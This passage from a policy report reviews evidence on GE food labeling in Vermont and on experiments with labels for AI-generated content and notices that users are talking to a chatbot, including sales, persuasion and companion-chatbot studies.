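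Kolodinsky and Lusk did not establish why labels would reduce opposition, but they suggest that labels may give shoppers a sense of control, which other researchers have linked to seeing less risk. Lusk has also suggested that people who see the label on a brand they trust may decide the ingredients must be acceptable.

The survey is stronger evidence that the labels caused no lasting increase in opposition than that they reduced it. Opposition was no higher in March 2017 than three years earlier, despite the labels and the publicity about them.

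### What shoppers bought

Attitudes can change without affecting purchases, so Adalja and colleagues studied breakfast cereal sales in more than 10,000 grocery stores between 2012 and 2017. They followed GE cereals from General Mills, Kellogg's and Post, which together had over 87 percent of the national market. These companies began labeling their GE cereals nationwide in April 2016.

The economists compared Vermont with a weighted mix of counties in Maine where cereal sales had previously followed a similar pattern. In the six months after Vermont's law took effect, GE cereals' share of sales rose by 1.7 percentage points relative to the Maine counties. The share of cereals with a voluntary non-GMO label fell by 0.6 points. Both changes were small enough to be chance, although the margin of error doesn't rule out a fall of about 2 points in GE cereals' share.

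Because shoppers in Maine saw the same labels, this comparison measures whether people in Vermont paid more attention to them once the law took effect, not what would have happened without them. The economists also looked for a change within Vermont starting in April 2016, when the first labels could have reached the shelves, and found none. The labels were inconspicuous, and the companies had done little to publicize them.

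In *Consumer purchasing response to mandatory genetically engineered labeling* (2022), Fan, Stevens and Thomas compared soup sales in Vermont stores with those in other states. During the month Vermont's labeling law was in force, sales of GE-labeled soup fell by 5.9 percent, while sales of non-GMO products rose by 2.5 percent and organic products by 1.7 percent. All three trends reversed after Congress replaced the law.

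The soup carried the same label in the control states, Oregon and Washington. Grow's *The Food Label Effect*, an article in a University of Wisconsin magazine, therefore attributes the fall to the attention the law drew to the label, beyond the information on the can. In *Consumer Purchasing Response to Genetically Engineered Labeling*, an earlier draft of the study, Thomas, Fan and Stevens (2020) explain that Vermont's grace periods made it hard to know which products had labels in July 2016, so they chose soup from Campbell's, which had announced its labels early.

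The published study reports that sales of the soup rose by 6 percent after Congress replaced the law, and suggests that attitudes toward GE food had improved. In the 2020 draft, however, sales recovered only partly. The evidence for improved attitudes is therefore weaker than the evidence for a brief drop in sales.

The cereal and soup results are both consistent with most shoppers ignoring the label except during the few weeks when it was in the news. If cereal sales had fallen by 5.9 percent in July and then returned to normal, the average fall over six months would have been about 1 percent, which the cereal study could easily have missed.

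### The effect of the political fight

The debate over labeling seems to have changed purchases more than the labels did. Adalja and colleagues found that non-GMO cereals gained about 1.6 percentage points more market share in Vermont than in comparison counties after the state House passed the labeling bill in May 2013. They measured this gain up to March 2016, before any mandatory labels appeared.

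Other states had similar increases, including some that never enforced a labeling law. The economists used Google searches for "GMO" to measure local interest and found that new non-GMO cereals sold better where and when more people were searching. The published version, *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects* (Adalja, Liaukonyte and colleagues, 2023), estimates that differences in awareness tied to legislation explain 36 percent of the adoption of new non-GMO products.

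This figure is less certain than the sales data. People who already wanted to avoid GE food may have both searched more and bought more non-GMO cereal, and the economists acknowledge that they could not fully separate awareness from existing preferences. But searches a year later did not predict current sales, so the result is less likely to reflect only long-standing differences between states.

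General Mills and Kellogg's were among the companies that spent the most to fight state labeling laws. If these estimates are right, that fight helped sell non-GMO cereal, including some that Kellogg's made under its Kashi brand.

### How manufacturers changed their recipes

Sugar shows how a labeling law can affect producers even when shoppers barely react. Almost all US sugar beets are genetically engineered, but sugarcane is not. The refined sugars are chemically identical, and food companies had long treated them as interchangeable. But under Vermont's law, a product made with beet sugar could need a label, while the same product made with cane sugar might not.

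In late 2015 and early 2016, Hershey, Campbell and other food companies announced that they would switch from beet to cane sugar. In *Impacts of Mandatory GE Food Labeling*, Carter and Schaefer (2018) note that several of the companies explicitly blamed Vermont's law and the lack of a federal one. From 2008 to 2015, the two sugars' prices never differed by more than 2 cents a pound. The gap then grew to as much as 7.9 cents, with cane 27 percent more expensive than beet.

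Paying the higher price could still be worthwhile for a company. Suppose a box of cereal contains a quarter of a pound of beet sugar and no other GE ingredient, and the company earns 50 cents on each box. At the widest price gap, cane sugar would add about 2 cents to the cost of a box, or 4 percent of the profit. Switching would therefore be profitable if the company expected a GE label to reduce its sales by more than 4 percent. The company has to decide based on how it fears shoppers will react, so it may change the recipe even if the label would not have affected sales.

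Carter and Schaefer used statistical tests to find when beet and cane sugar prices diverged. The most likely dates were May 2016 and July 2016, the month Vermont's law took effect. They used world sugar prices to estimate what US prices would have been without the law, and concluded that the law made beet sugar about 13 percent cheaper and cane sugar about 1 percent more expensive.

The estimate for beet sugar is more reliable than the one for cane. It stayed between 10 and 16 percent when the economists changed their assumptions, while the increase for cane ranged from 1 to 13 percent. Good weather produced an unusually large beet crop that year, which could also have lowered prices. But if buyers had still regarded the two sugars as interchangeable, a large crop should have lowered both prices instead of creating a gap between them.

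Beet processors lost about $435 million in the year after the law took effect, and cane refiners gained about $40 million. Most of the difference was a saving for food companies that kept buying beet sugar at lower prices, not a loss to the economy as a whole. The gains from cane sugar seem to have gone to refiners rather than farmers, since raw cane prices did not rise with refined prices.

The price gap outlasted Vermont's law. Carter and Schaefer suggest that once a company has advertised a product as non-GMO, returning to GE ingredients could look like a decline in quality and draw protests. Their data end in December 2017, a year before the federal rule exempted most beet sugar from disclosure, so the data cannot show whether companies eventually switched back. Voluntary non-GMO labels also gave companies a reason to choose cane sugar and may account for part of the gap.

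This change in recipes benefited people who objected to how farmers grew GE beets, even if they never read a label.

### Do GE labels act as a warning?

Surveys and experiments often show stronger reactions to GE labels than store data do. Refrigerated & Frozen Foods' *Survey* reports that the International Food Information Council Foundation tested the proposed federal labels in 2018. The test covered three symbols and two versions of the printed text, and every combination increased people's concerns, especially about health.

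Kim, Kim and Arora (2021), in *GMO Labeling Policy and Consumer Choice*, also conclude that GMO labels lead many people to think non-GMO products are better. Shoppers then pay less attention to price, which lets companies charge more for non-GMO food. But in two experiments with hypothetical food choices, the economists Costanigro and Lusk found that any such effect was too small to detect consistently.

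Adalja and colleagues cite reviews of earlier research in which people said they would pay, on average, over 40 percent more for non-GMO food. One review found that much of the variation between estimates came from how researchers asked the question. People may also overstate what they would pay when they are not spending their own money.

Experiments can also exaggerate a label's effect because participants who are asked to judge a package have to look at it, whereas most shoppers in a store may never notice the small print. A label that worries people who read it in an experiment may therefore not worry many shoppers.

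Timing may explain some of the remaining disagreement. The 2018 test recorded people's first reactions, but Kolodinsky and Lusk surveyed Vermonters four and eight months after the law took effect. A label could cause concern at first and then become familiar. The brief fall in soup sales fits this explanation, though sales could also have recovered because the news coverage ended.

### What is known about the federal label

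Researchers have much less evidence on the federal label, which became mandatory in January 2022. A year later, IPM Newsroom's *GMO food labeling has been required in the U.S. for a year* reported that the Department of Agriculture had received only 11 complaints about missing disclosures and had closed six on procedural grounds. Companies may have been complying, but shoppers also cannot easily tell when a disclosure is missing. William Hallman of Rutgers University was still studying how many people had noticed the labels.

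The cereal study's economists expected the federal label to have no short-run effect on sales. In Chicago Booth's *Why the New Federal GMO Food Labels Are Unlikely to Affect Sales*, Liaukonytė said shoppers who cared about GMOs had already decided what to buy. She thought preferences could still change in the longer run if the law kept raising awareness.

That was a forecast based mainly on Vermont, and the federal label is probably weaker. Linlin Fan, who worked on the soup study, told Penn State that Vermont required a written statement on food with as little as 0.9 percent GE ingredients, and that the federal rule is looser about both the form of disclosure and the threshold. The federal label may also have less effect on recipes, because companies do not need to replace refined ingredients that are exempt.

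A direct test of how food labels affect consumers' purchases and producers' sales was only beginning in late 2024. *Making informed decisions* (2024) announces the study, a University of Kentucky project funded by the Department of Agriculture.

### Is a mandatory label worth its cost?

*Mandatory or voluntary labeling of genetically modified foods* cites the economists Bovay and Alston, who argue that mandatory labels may impose significant costs for negligible benefits if shoppers do not care whether food is genetically modified. Thomas and colleagues explain that opponents of GE labels went further and argued that the demand for a "right to know" rested on a misunderstanding of the science.

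A more practical objection is that voluntary labels already met the need. The Non-GMO Project, a nonprofit, began certifying products in 2010, and sales of food with its label exceeded $26 billion in 2019. Adalja and colleagues conclude that people who wanted to avoid GE food were already using such labels. This would explain why Vermont's mandatory labels had so little effect on sales.

Voluntary labels leave some shoppers worse off than mandatory ones would. Companies have to pay for certification, so a product without a non-GMO label may contain GE ingredients or may be free of them but uncertified. In the seven states with major labeling campaigns, non-GMO cereal cost about 20 percent more per ounce than GE cereal from the three largest companies. The products differed in other ways, so certification does not account for the whole price difference. Under mandatory labeling, a shopper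 on a tight budget might look for a cheap cereal without a GE label rather than pay extra for a certified one.

Supporters can also argue that sales are the wrong measure for a label meant to inform a choice. About 15 percent of all the Vermonters in the telephone survey said they had used a GE label to act on a preference they already had. Some may have exaggerated, since a change in buying on that scale should have shown up in the cereal data. Others may already have been avoiding GE food and used the label to confirm their choice, in which case it was useful to them even though it did not change what they bought.

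A mandatory label adds the most when people care about a fact and have no other way to learn it. Shoppers could already avoid much GE food by looking for an organic or non-GMO label. The small effect on sales in Vermont is therefore weaker evidence about disclosures in markets without voluntary labels.

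## What experiments show about labels on AI-generated content

People who see an AI label usually learn how the content was made, and they become somewhat less likely to believe a fake picture. Labels do less to stop AI-written arguments from persuading people. They can also make people trust unlabeled content more, even when it is false.

Most of this evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show people the same post and randomly assign who sees it with a label. Random assignment makes it easier to tell what the label caused. But as in experiments on food labels, participants probably pay closer attention than in ordinary life. Data from real platforms avoid this problem, but other changes at the same time can distort the results.

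### Do people see a label?

Many AI-generated posts have no label. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). They uploaded files that were made with ten popular AI tools and contained standard embedded markers, and the platforms labeled 61 percent of them. Experts also checked 500 public posts on sensitive subjects for deepfakes. The deepfakes they found had a median of 160,000 views, and the platforms had labeled only 33 percent of them.

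People can miss a label on a post. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), some participants said they did not at first notice a small banner below a picture, although they had only one post to look at. Michael Wessel, a researcher quoted by Copenhagen Business School, said that "many AI labels today are easy to overlook", which lets platforms meet transparency rules with labels that users are unlikely to notice.

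### Do people learn that AI made the content?

The clearest evidence comes from *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025). In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author.

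The AI label raised the share of participants who thought AI had written the message from 31 percent to 94.6 percent. A small tag in a busy feed would probably have less effect.

A label's wording affects what people learn from it. Wittenberg and colleagues found that people better understood how a picture was made when it was labeled "AI-generated" than when it was labeled "False" or "Misleading". *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), an experiment with 105 people, found that more detailed labels were clearer and more informative, and did not make people less willing to engage with the picture.

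People can also read too much into a label. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested headlines on 4,976 people in the US and UK. Participants tended to assume that AI had done all the work, so a journalist who used AI only to polish a headline could lose readers' trust in the whole article. A more precise label could show which parts of a work AI changed, but *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) notes that researchers know less about how to do this for pictures and video.

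### Do people believe labeled content less?

Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans posts with AI-generated pictures that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Every label they tested reduced belief in the post's claim. The table gives the changes in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers varied.

| Wording | Change in belief compared with no label |
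|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | −0.14 |
| "False" | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | −0.27 |
| "AI-generated", with a warning that the picture could mislead | −0.34 |

These effects are modest. If answers followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.14 would leave the average person with weaker belief than 56 percent of the unlabeled group, and a fall of 0.34 would leave them with weaker belief than 63 percent. The last row comes from a separate experiment, so small differences between it and the other rows may mean little.

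Every picture in these experiments was misleading, so any fall in belief was an improvement. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) also tested true claims. The researchers showed 1,354 people in the US and EU 24 posts each, half with AI-generated pictures and half with human-made ones. Half the claims in each set were true. For example, one post correctly reported that Lady Gaga would appear in a television series, but used an AI-generated picture.

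A control group saw no labels. Two other groups saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of some pictures, and in one of these groups a third of the posts were deliberately mislabeled. Labels had different effects on different posts:

- **False claims with AI pictures:** People correctly rejected 84.9 percent of these claims when the picture had a label and 82.1 percent when it did not.
- **True claims with AI pictures:** People in the groups with labels were less likely to believe them.
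- **False claims with human-made pictures:** People in the groups with labels were more likely to believe them.

Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The researchers concluded that participants used the label as a shortcut to judge the claim instead of thinking harder about it. But correctly labeling a picture as AI-generated does not show whether its caption is true.

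Altay and Gilardi found a similar problem with text. Labeling a headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate whether it was true or false, and whether a person or AI had written it, so the label didn't make them better at spotting errors.

### Do labels make AI content less persuasive?

The policy messages that Gallegos and colleagues tested raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The AI label made almost no difference, with support an estimated 0.11 points higher than without the label (margin of error from −1.73 to 1.96). The label could therefore have reduced the messages' effect, but probably by less than a fifth. It also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the messages were or whether they would share them.

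This result may not apply to every kind of message. The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views, and asked the model for arguments based on evidence and expert opinion. An argument for paying athletes can be equally good whether a person or a machine wrote it, but a moving story about the writer's own childhood would probably lose more of its force if readers learned that a machine wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues also expect that labels could matter more for messages that sound more human.

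*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made people in the UK rate policy content as less accurate and take less interest in the policy, but did not significantly change their support for it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when told that AI, rather than a person, had written them. Both findings can be right, because people may rate an argument poorly and still come to agree more with its conclusion.

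The label in the Gallegos experiment still worked as a notice to prevent deception, because nearly everyone who saw it knew that AI had written the message.

Deepfakes raise a harder problem, because knowing that a video is fake should change what people conclude from it. Clark and Lewandowsky's *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, on videos in which someone seemed to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. In two of the experiments, the speaker was a fictional local politician talking in a bar.

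Clark and Lewandowsky found that many participants relied on a fabricated video confession when judging the person's guilt, despite being warned that the video was fake. They found this even among participants who said they believed the warning. However, the experiments were fairly small, and nobody could have known anything about a fictional politician beforehand, so participants may have relied on the video because they had little else to go on.

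In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports that deepfakes reduced support for politicians even when viewers suspected the footage was false, and that fact-checks did not undo all the harm. So although a label may be enough to tell readers who wrote an argument, it may not protect a person from a fabricated video.

### Sharing, likes and money

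In experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, an "AI-generated" label barely changed people's stated willingness to share a misleading picture. The estimated drops were 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, both small enough to be due to chance. In the first experiment, labels such as "Manipulated" and "False" did reduce willingness to share. But Altay and Gilardi found that the "AI-generated" label alone made people less willing to share headlines. The results may differ because people share striking pictures for fun but have little reason to share a headline they doubt.

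What people say they would share only roughly predicts what they do share. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024), in *Made with AI*, therefore studied more than 1.1 million TikTok posts from before and after the platform began requiring creators to disclose AI-generated content. They found that posts with disclosures received 7 to 8 percent fewer likes. Their experiments suggest that viewers felt less connected to the creators, partly because the posts seemed to have taken less effort.

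*The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports that after another large video platform introduced a disclosure policy, plays and likes of AI videos fell in general, but labeled AI videos did better than unlabeled ones. These results are preliminary. Creators who disclose their use of AI may also make better videos, which could explain the difference instead of the label.

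The largest effect in these field studies was on fundraising. In August 2023 the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to explain how their projects used AI. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) uses difference-in-differences to compare AI projects with other projects before and after the change. Funds raised by AI projects fell by 39.8 percent, and the number of backers fell by 23.9 percent.

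By these figures, a project that would have raised $10,000 from 100 backers before the disclosure rule would raise $6,020 from about 76 backers after it, and the average pledge would fall from $100 to $79. But public opinion about AI may have worsened in the same months, which would have hurt AI projects even without the rule.

Disclosure had a much larger effect on Kickstarter than on TikTok, perhaps because backers risk money on a product that does not exist yet, while liking a video involves no risk. Backers also depend on the creator's skill, and Wang and Liang found in online experiments that greater use of AI made creators seem less competent.

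There is less evidence from China since its labeling rules took effect in September 2025. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) describes a guesthouse owner who posted an AI-generated video of his "new Maybach" the month before the rules took effect. Old friends called to ask for loans, and he thought a label would have prevented this. But one story from a state news agency can't show how well the rules work.

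*The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested clear labels, ambiguous labels and no label on 760 people, using imitations of TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili. Ambiguous labels made people more likely to avoid the content. China requires platforms to use less certain wording when they only suspect AI was involved, so honestly stating doubt might drive some viewers away. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*, a trial registered in January 2026, is designed to test labels such as "Pure AI" and "Human-AI Collaborative" on a real knowledge-sharing platform.

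### What happens to unlabeled content

Senator Becker objects that visible labels make unlabeled content seem authentic. This objection matters most when platforms miss many AI pictures. If a feed contains 1,000 pictures, 300 of them made by AI, and the platform labels 60 percent of those 300, then 120 AI pictures remain unlabeled.

1. The platform labels 180 AI pictures and misses 120.
2. The feed has 820 unlabeled pictures, made up of 700 real ones and the 120 that the platform missed.
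3. About 15 percent of the unlabeled pictures, or one in seven, are therefore AI-made.

The result depends on how many AI pictures the platform labels:

| Share of AI pictures labeled | AI pictures missed | All unlabeled pictures | Share of unlabeled pictures made by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 33% | 201 | 901 | 22% |
| 60% | 120 | 820 | 15% |
| 90% | 30 | 730 | 4% |

Labeling AI-generated pictures makes the unlabeled ones more likely to be real, so it is reasonable to trust them somewhat more. But people may mistake a missing label for proof that a picture is real. People who intend to deceive have the most reason to avoid labels, so the pictures a platform misses may be the most harmful.

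In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this side effect on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person saw 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures. In two of the three groups, half of the AI pictures had a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

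Both labels lowered the ratings of the labeled pictures by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or just under 0.3 standard deviations. Seeing labels on other pictures raised the ratings of unlabeled ones by 0.019, about a fifth as much. But the increase was clear only for real photographs, whose ratings rose by 0.024. The increase of 0.011 for unlabeled AI pictures could be due to chance.

If these estimates applied to the feed of 1,000 pictures, labels would do more good than harm. One viewer's ratings would fall by a total of about 16 points across the 180 labeled AI pictures and rise by a total of about 1 point across the 120 AI pictures left unlabeled. But this comparison treats every picture as equally important, and one convincing fake could do more damage than 100 harmless ones.

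Another problem is real photographs with false captions, such as a picture of a concert crowd that someone claims shows a riot. These photographs need no AI label, but Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people believed false claims with human-made pictures more often when other posts had labels. Labeling every AI picture correctly would not avoid this effect.

Participants relied on labels even though many doubted them. In the group where every AI picture had a label, 67 percent later said they had noticed unlabeled AI pictures, though the question may have prompted that answer. This suggests that general skepticism about labels does not stop people from using them as a shortcut.

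The side effect does not appear in every experiment. Altay and Gilardi labeled only half the AI headlines shown to one group, but found no increase in trust in the unlabeled ones, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues note. People may respond differently to pictures and text.

Explaining the labeling policy may not prevent the problem. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research on fact-checking in which warnings on some items made the others seem more credible, even after researchers explained the policy. Pawelczyk and colleagues point to a more promising solution from an earlier experiment with news headlines, in which adding a "Verified" label to some true headlines removed the extra trust in unlabeled ones. The markers that California will require in new cameras from 2028 could help platforms do something similar for photographs.

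### How creators respond

A disclosure rule can change what creators produce as well as what viewers think. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), an economic analysis, considers creators who can avoid AI, use it openly or use it and hide it. If AI saves a creator $5 on a video that would otherwise earn $100, but a label reduces the earnings by $8, the creator is $3 worse off using AI openly than avoiding it.

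- If the creator uses AI and discloses it, she loses $3 compared with avoiding AI.
- If she hides it and nobody finds out, she gains $5.
- If the platform detects and labels half of all hidden AI videos, she can expect to lose $4 from labels, so hiding it gains her only $1 on average.

In this example, an honest creator would stop using AI, while a less honest one would keep using it without disclosing it. Hiding AI use would become unprofitable if detection improved, or if the penalty for each undisclosed AI video the platform caught were more than $2. Food companies that replaced beet sugar with cane sugar to avoid a GE label acted like the honest creator. But a creator can hide her use of AI more easily than a food company can hide its ingredients, because she has no supplier records for a regulator to audit.

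Creators leave many AI posts unlabeled. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an August 2025 study of TikTok accounts that used AI agents to produce posts. Creators applied TikTok's label to 30 percent of the posts and mentioned AI in the captions of another 12 percent, while TikTok itself labeled 1 percent. The figures don't show how many creators were deliberately hiding AI and how many did not know or care about the rules.

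Cautious creators might instead label everything, including photographs with only minor AI edits. If the feed of 1,000 pictures had labels on all 300 AI pictures and on 500 of the 700 real ones, only 37.5 percent of labeled pictures would be AI-made. Platforms can cause the same problem by labeling too much. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their pictures. The new wording caused less offense but gave viewers less information about what AI had done.

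More informative disclosures could give creators less reason to hide their use of AI. Wang and Liang found that Kickstarter projects lost less funding when creators' explanations of how they used AI were detailed and seemed authentic, but lost more when the descriptions were very upbeat. If a creator writes that AI drew the background scenery but she designed every character, backers learn more about her own work than they would from a label that says only "AI-generated."

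## What experiments show about telling people they are talking to a machine

In 2019, two experiments found that people bought less from bots, and cooperated less with them, when they knew they were dealing with a machine. More recent results are mixed. A notice can change what people do if they would otherwise take the chatbot for a person, but it has little effect on people who already know it is a machine, as users of companion chatbots usually do. No published trial appears to have tested the repeated reminders that New York and California require.

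### Two results from 2019

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from a chatbot or a human. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent.

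Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The undisclosed chatbot had performed as well as skilled workers, so poor performance does not explain the loss. The loss was smaller among customers who had used AI before, which suggests it might shrink as AI becomes more familiar.

The other experiment paired people with a human or a bot in a game that rewarded cooperation. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency-efficiency tradeoff in human-machine cooperation*, found that bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when players knew they were playing with a bot. Players kept their bias against bots even after the bots had cooperated with them.

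### Purchases

A later field experiment found a much smaller loss. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports on calls that a Chinese freight platform's voice chatbot made to 11,000 truck drivers. Telling drivers at the start that they were talking to a chatbot made them about 11 percent less likely to respond. The paper's manuscript number dates from 2022, so the chatbot was probably older than current models.

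Adding interjections and filler words to the chatbot's speech made drivers more likely to respond, even when it identified itself as a chatbot. A company could therefore give the required notice but offset its effect with humanlike speech.

The best recent sales figures come from a company's test of its own AI sales agent, Javo. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from May to September 2026 on 20 websites with staffed live chat. Some visitors got Javo, which introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant, and others got the site's human staff. Among visitors who used the chat, 11.26 percent of those who got Javo went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20 percent of those who got human staff.

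The trial did not test disclosure, because Javo always identified itself. But the trial's results make a loss as large as the one in 2019 hard to believe. If the notice had cut Javo's success rate by 79.7 percent, to 11.26 percent, the rate without it would have been 55 percent, about five times that of the human staff.

The two settings also differ. Website visitors chose to start a chat, while the customers in 2019 received a sales call. Visitors who disliked AI may have ignored Javo, and the comparison excludes anyone who did. A better test would randomly hide the notice from some visitors and count everyone who came to the site.

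*Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) is a registered trial in which an AI voice agent calls 8,000 customers to arrange appointments. The trial tests whether customers respond better when the agent explains why the company is using AI, but the registry lists no results yet.

The purchase results support requiring a notice at the start of a sales conversation whenever a customer might be misled, as Maine does. Some customers in the call experiments acted differently once they knew they were talking to a machine, so that fact mattered to them. Javo's results suggest that an honest business can still make sales after giving the notice.

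### Cooperation

There is less recent evidence on cooperation. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, had 30 people play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate:

- If both cooperate, each gets 3 points.
- If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5.
- If neither cooperates, each gets 1.

Over 50 rounds, two players who always cooperated would earn 150 points each, while two who never did would earn 50. The researchers told participants that they were playing against a person in one session, a rule-based program in another and a language model in a third, but the opponent was always OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. What participants were told about their opponent still affected most measures of cooperation.

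Thirty players are too few to show how large the effect is, and newer models have replaced GPT-4 Turbo. But the result somewhat supports the European Commission's advice that AI agents should identify themselves to strangers, who will probably assume a person is contacting them.

### Persuasion

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the kind of notice that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires, in the week before that provision took effect. In the experiment, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice. Another saw an AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the label, the banner and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would defend and an order to hide its aim of persuading them.

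| Notice | Average shift toward the chatbot's position, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI identity | 13.1 points |
| AI identity, purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The identity notice made no meaningful difference, probably because people did not need it. Even in the group without a notice, at least 98 percent said afterward that they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

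In two other experiments, a chatbot labeled as AI for some participants and presented as a person to others tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and the rest that they were talking to an "expert", and found no significant difference in how much the two groups' beliefs changed. But only 45 percent of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human, and 21 percent suspected it was AI.

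In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) used more elaborate deception on people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. Some participants thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, and the chatbot's replies were delayed and contained spelling mistakes. Their confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 13 points, compared with 7 points among participants who knew they were talking to AI.

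Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Those who remained may have been easier to persuade, so the true difference could be smaller. The researchers also think the label may matter more for health, where people may be more wary of AI.

These results fit together if a notice works mainly by correcting a mistake. Its average effect would then depend on how many people are mistaken and how much the truth changes their response. Suppose that learning the truth makes a mistaken person 5.9 points less persuaded, the difference Ballot and colleagues found:

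- If 2 percent of people would otherwise take the chatbot for a human, a notice reduces average persuasion by about 0.1 points.
- If 60 percent would, it reduces average persuasion by about 3.5 points.

This supports limiting notices to cases where people might be misled, as Maine and the EU do. The health result also supports Utah's stricter rule for doctors and other licensed professionals.

Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do can affect them more than telling them that it is a machine, but a short label may not be enough. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), warning shoppers that a chatbot was promoting certain products did not significantly reduce its influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave participants far more detail by showing them the chatbot's instructions. Because a campaign could lie about its purpose, the two researchers recommend making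 such disclosures binding and open to audit.

### Trust

People can come to trust an adviser even when they know it is a machine. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 94 percent of participants who had talked to an AI adviser recognized it as AI. A helpful track record still made the AI more persuasive, though it did not make human advisers more persuasive.

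In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, telling people they were talking to a chatbot did not make them feel colder toward it or more manipulated. Participants who also saw the chatbot's instructions rated it about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale and found the conversation more manipulative. Warnings about a specific fault can reduce trust in AI chatbots generally. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that this trust fell slightly when people were told a model was politically biased.

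Less trust is an improvement only if customers had trusted the chatbot more than its accuracy justified. A notice that a machine is answering gives them no information about how often it is wrong.

### Attachment to companion chatbots

Users can become attached to companion chatbots without mistaking them for people. *She’s Like a Person but Better* (2025) describes users with deep emotional attachments who still denied that their chatbots had human qualities such as sentience. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), some users became dependent after confiding in a chatbot and receiving support. One wrote, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI".

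Most people do not become attached to a companion chatbot just by trying one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some people to use a companion chatbot and others to play word games. In a survey four weeks after the study ended, 14 of 65 chatbot users said they had kept using the chatbot, while 40 of 65 word-game players said they had kept playing. But people who seek out a companion chatbot may be lonelier than people assigned to use one.

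Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 chatbot users for four weeks and found that those who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Trust may have increased dependence, or people who were becoming dependent may have grown more trusting.

### Do repeated reminders help?

New York requires companion chatbots to remind all users every three hours that they are not talking to a human, while California requires this only for known minors. *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026) reports that New York's reminder must also tell users that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion". Supporters of these laws expect people to depend less on a chatbot if they keep in mind that it is a machine.

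The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in a February 2026 opinion paper. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their argument:

1. Companion users already know that the chatbot is not human, and this does not prevent attachment.
2. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so, they believe, will not judge them. Confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder could increase it.
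3. A reminder can sadden people who feel that nobody else supports them.
4. In the most extreme cases, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality.

The first point has the most evidence, but it is in tension with the others. If a reminder has no effect on people who already know, it should not make them confide more or feel sadder. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo could reply that a reminder makes people think about something they already know. But legislators can make the same argument and expect the user to close the app and call a friend. Only an experiment can show whether users more often do that or confide more and feel sadder.

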